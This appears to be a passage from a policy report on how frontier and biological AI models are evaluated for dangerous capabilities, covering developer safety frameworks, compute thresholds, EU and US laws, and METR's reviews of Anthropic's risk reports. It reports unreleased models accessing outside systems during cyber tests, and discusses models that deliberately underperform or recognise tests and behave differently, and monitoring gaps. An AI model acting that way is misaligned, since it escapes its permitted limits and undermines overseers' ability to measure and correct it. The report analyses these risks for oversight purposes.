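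Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also lack a reliable source of correct answers. A researcher who doubts a prediction about gene activity can measure the gene. Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so evaluators use safer substitutes and must argue that these represent the real task. Some substitutes are poor. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test because its answer key came from another model's predictions, so a high score might have reflected skill at imitating that model's mistakes. Anthropic plans to drop a different test because a design that passes might not work in a laboratory.

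SecureBio proposes linking cheap tests to a few large uplift studies as a partial remedy. Researchers would record where people failed even with a model's help, find or write test questions about the same steps, and see whether newer models do better on them. This approach resembles checking a metric against known controls, but it would require uplift studies with clearer results than the 2026 laboratory trial produced.

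Access is another difference. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could rerun published biology models on public data. Outsiders can do the same with Beam, but they can test an unreleased commercial model only if the developer lets them. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, including a helpful-only version, and measured 57.8 per cent on the VCT with refusals left out, close to OpenAI's own figure. That agreement is useful evidence, but such testing happens by invitation, and SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Secrecy also limits checks on the tests themselves, because publishing the most realistic questions could help people who want to cause harm.

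Biologists can spend two years finding out that a model is no better than an average, and the finding will still be useful to anyone who uses that model. A frontier model may have several successors by then. Finding no dangerous capability in an old model gives little reassurance about a new one, but a capability found in the old model is likely to be present in later models of the same kind unless their developers have removed it. Evaluators therefore have to repeat tests more often when they find no dangerous capability than when they find one.

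## Deployment and policy decisions that rest on capability claims

A test score affects a model's release only through a rule about how to act on it. Developers wrote most of the rules for frontier models. Their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities, called thresholds, and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Lawmakers have added other rules, most of which apply above a certain amount of training computation, which a developer can calculate without testing the model.

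### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Under the early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each model had to meet an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections matched to its capabilities. Until May 2025 every model was at ASL-2. Anthropic trained these models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and answers and block a narrow class of harmful ones. It also adds more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed.

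The policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections without determining whether they were required, and said it might remove them if later tests showed the model didn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company took these steps because it expected a growing risk that its next models would reach the threshold.

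The evidence on Opus 4 was ambiguous. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and they scored 25 per cent with only the internet and 63 per cent with the model. That gain is large, but the trial scored only written plans, and the laboratory trial of novices has since shown that such gains may carry over very little to practical work.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

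Both companies acted because they could not show that the capability was absent. That was reasonable, given the harm that could follow from missing a dangerous model. But safeguards applied under this rule are hard to lift, because a saturated test can rarely show that a model doesn't need them. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity too (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

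A safeguard adopted as a precaution can also protect less than intended if it has gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The decision to apply ASL-3 may have been right even if the protection fell short of what the decision assumed.

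### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for this threat. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

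The policy does not specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot give this detail in advance, and asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This avoids a fixed score that every new model soon exceeds. It also leaves more to judgement, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

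The threshold for AI that automates AI research is based on the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not on a test of a model. A model can reach it if that pace doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

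The rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitments. The old policy required the company to reduce risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates Anthropic's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly supports the change, preferring honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep, but points out that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

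In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and published a second document relating it to the law. In August, an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules.

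OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Unlike the biology decision of 2025, this decision rested on positive evidence of the capability. It also shows why a threshold for development requires tests during training: if the first serious test comes just before release, the developer has already finished the stage that the safeguards were meant to cover.

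Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it aspires to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. It acknowledged that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

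In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put into practice safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before public release. Some of the measures are easier to check than any claim about a model's abilities. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection and that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

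A safety case usually has several layers. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, is not inclined to, and would be caught by monitors if it tried. If each layer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the three fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could make all three arguments wrong at once. If the chance of this is 2 per cent, the total risk is at least 2 per cent, twenty times the first estimate. The hard part of a safety case is therefore showing that its layers do not depend on the same evidence.

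### A compute threshold for biological models

The first US rule on frontier models was meant to avoid such judgements by setting a threshold on training compute. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

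A common approximation for training a language model, which also works for models of DNA, is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, 22 times the biological threshold. AlphaFold2, whose predictions changed structural biology, used roughly 3 × 10²¹ by Epoch AI's estimate, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The biological threshold would not have applied to scGPT, which was trained on gene activity rather than sequences.

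The retests only partly support the premise that more computation means more capability. Larger DNA models tend to score higher, but Ledneva and colleagues found many exceptions. The choice of training data can affect a model's danger more than its average performance. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model did poorly on those viruses. Including them would have raised the risk while barely changing the amount of computation. Later fine-tuning can also add an ability using a tiny fraction of the original computation.

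Training computation nevertheless has practical advantages that no capability test shares. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the number of chips and the planned running time, and neither weak elicitation nor underperformance by the model can lower it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it on these grounds as a first filter for picking out models for closer examination, but warns against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The executive order mostly used it as a filter, because crossing the threshold triggered a report rather than a ban.

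A filter still fails if it misses too many of the models that matter, and a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 69,000 hours to perform 10²³ operations. At $2.50 an hour, that costs around $170,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. As chips get cheaper, more harmless models exceed the threshold, while better methods and data let developers train capable models below it.

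The retests do not show where a better threshold would be. They mostly measured performance on ordinary scientific tasks, such as finding promoters or labelling cells, and a model could do badly on those and still help with one dangerous step. A regulator could base the threshold on both the amount of computation and the type of training data, for example by asking for a report on any sizeable model trained on data from viruses that infect humans.

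### Rating biological tools from their papers

Another approach is to assess the tools one by one. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They found more than 1,100 tools and rated 57 leading ones, in categories such as protein design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. Thirteen fell into the highest-risk group, and eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

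The ratings combine judgements about how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse with judgements about how easily people could obtain and use it. The assessors judged abilities from published papers and documentation, not new experiments. The judgements about access are reliable because anyone can check whether a tool's weights are public. Those about capability depend on the developers' own results, and such results have often changed on retesting.

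Suppose a paper reports that a model's predictions of how tightly molecules bind to proteins have a correlation of 0.8 with measured values, but omits that the correlation falls to 0.5 on unfamiliar proteins. An assessor who has only the paper will rate the model too highly for work on a new target. Assessors can also underrate a model, because developers rarely test for misuse and a paper may omit an ability that would be useful to an attacker.

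An index like this is useful for deciding which tools to examine first. It is weaker grounds for restricting a particular tool, since that also restricts legitimate researchers. Testing the 13 highest-rated tools against simple baselines on harmless, unpublished data would cost little compared with an uplift study, and would help show which ratings reflect real ability.

### What the law requires

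Three laws now cover evaluations of frontier models, and none sets a lower computing threshold for biology models. Evo 2 was trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the thresholds in all three.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Evaluation | Required, with detailed standards in the code | Developers publish their approach and a summary of results | Similar to California |
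| Outside evaluators | Required by the code, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used them | Similar to California |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European rules go furthest. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

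The code addresses several of the faults that retests found in biology and medicine. Developers who sign it should provide evidence that an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure and that others can reproduce it. They should also guard against weak elicitation and against models that deliberately underperform. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations have the skills to do this work.

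California's law applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's summary. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must state how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. This is the closest any of the three comes to a rule against overclaiming, though a developer who sincerely trusted a poor test would probably not break it.

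New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Congress could still override both state laws. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

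These laws have made companies describe their practices in a comparable form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some used only internally. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding provisions on internal use, although some of the most capable models spend months inside a company before release. Lawmakers could make outside assessment more reliable by setting standards for the assessors. OpenAI has backed two California bills with that aim, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

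### What outsiders can check

Anyone could retest scGPT without a developer's permission because its weights, the gene-activity measurements and the benchmark code were all public. This openness helped both the sceptics and the defenders of such models.

When materials were missing, researchers usually could not complete the check. Graber and colleagues could retrain only two of the leading models for drug binding, and Fang and colleagues had to test another group's version of BioReason. AlphaFold3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code, which DeepMind released six months later after many scientists had protested.

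Outside evaluators of frontier models usually get API access, which lets them send prompts and receive answers. Some get it before release, and a few also get a version of the model without safety training. With this access they can compare a model with people or simple methods, repair a faulty grader, and try better prompts and tools, but they cannot search the training data for benchmark questions or run the random-weights control. Downloadable models such as Beam allow more checks, but their developers seldom publish all the training data either.

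Some outsiders receive documents as well as access to the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using a version that included five passages missing from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR did not rely on important information that the companies had removed from the report, except where METR notes otherwise.

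### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers can sometimes tell from documents alone that an argument is weak, even when its conclusion is right. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that its models carried a very low risk of automating research in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier trial of software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

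If METR had seen only that evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The decision was correct, but it rested on an inadequate argument, which could have led to the wrong decision about a more capable model.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the layered structure of a safety case. Its section on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into outside systems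 during tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

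They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

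A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capabilities may hold only until the next release, whereas a safeguard can keep working when a company replaces its model. And if weak elicitation led the tests to underestimate the models, the main reason for calling the risk low would weaken.

METR examined automated research again in November, with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

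The disagreement was partly about how to describe a number close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

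If 1.97 were an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44 per cent. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, though not to zero. "Not yet by a factor of 2" reported the central estimate fairly but did not show how close the decision was.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have several reasons to restrict access. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and anyone who has them can remove its safety training. Details of training methods help competitors, and a precise account of where monitoring fails could help people, or a future model that reads it, avoid detection. Publishing scGPT's weights carries few of these risks.

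METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim in November was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is also a safety argument if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous, but it serves the company's commercial interest too. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot weigh it themselves.

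One response is to give outside evaluators closer access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that since 15 October 2026, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under the older, more restrictive terms.

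Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might disqualify a financial auditor. METR does criticise Anthropic publicly in its reviews, but so far it has agreed with the company's overall verdict each time. The reviews therefore don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

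Anthropic's policy also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request formal external reviews. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one of the August report.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that better auditors would not be enough, because auditors need settled standards and no accepted method yet measures whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Researchers can only develop better standards if they can examine and dispute the evidence, as biologists did with the metrics for perturbation prediction.
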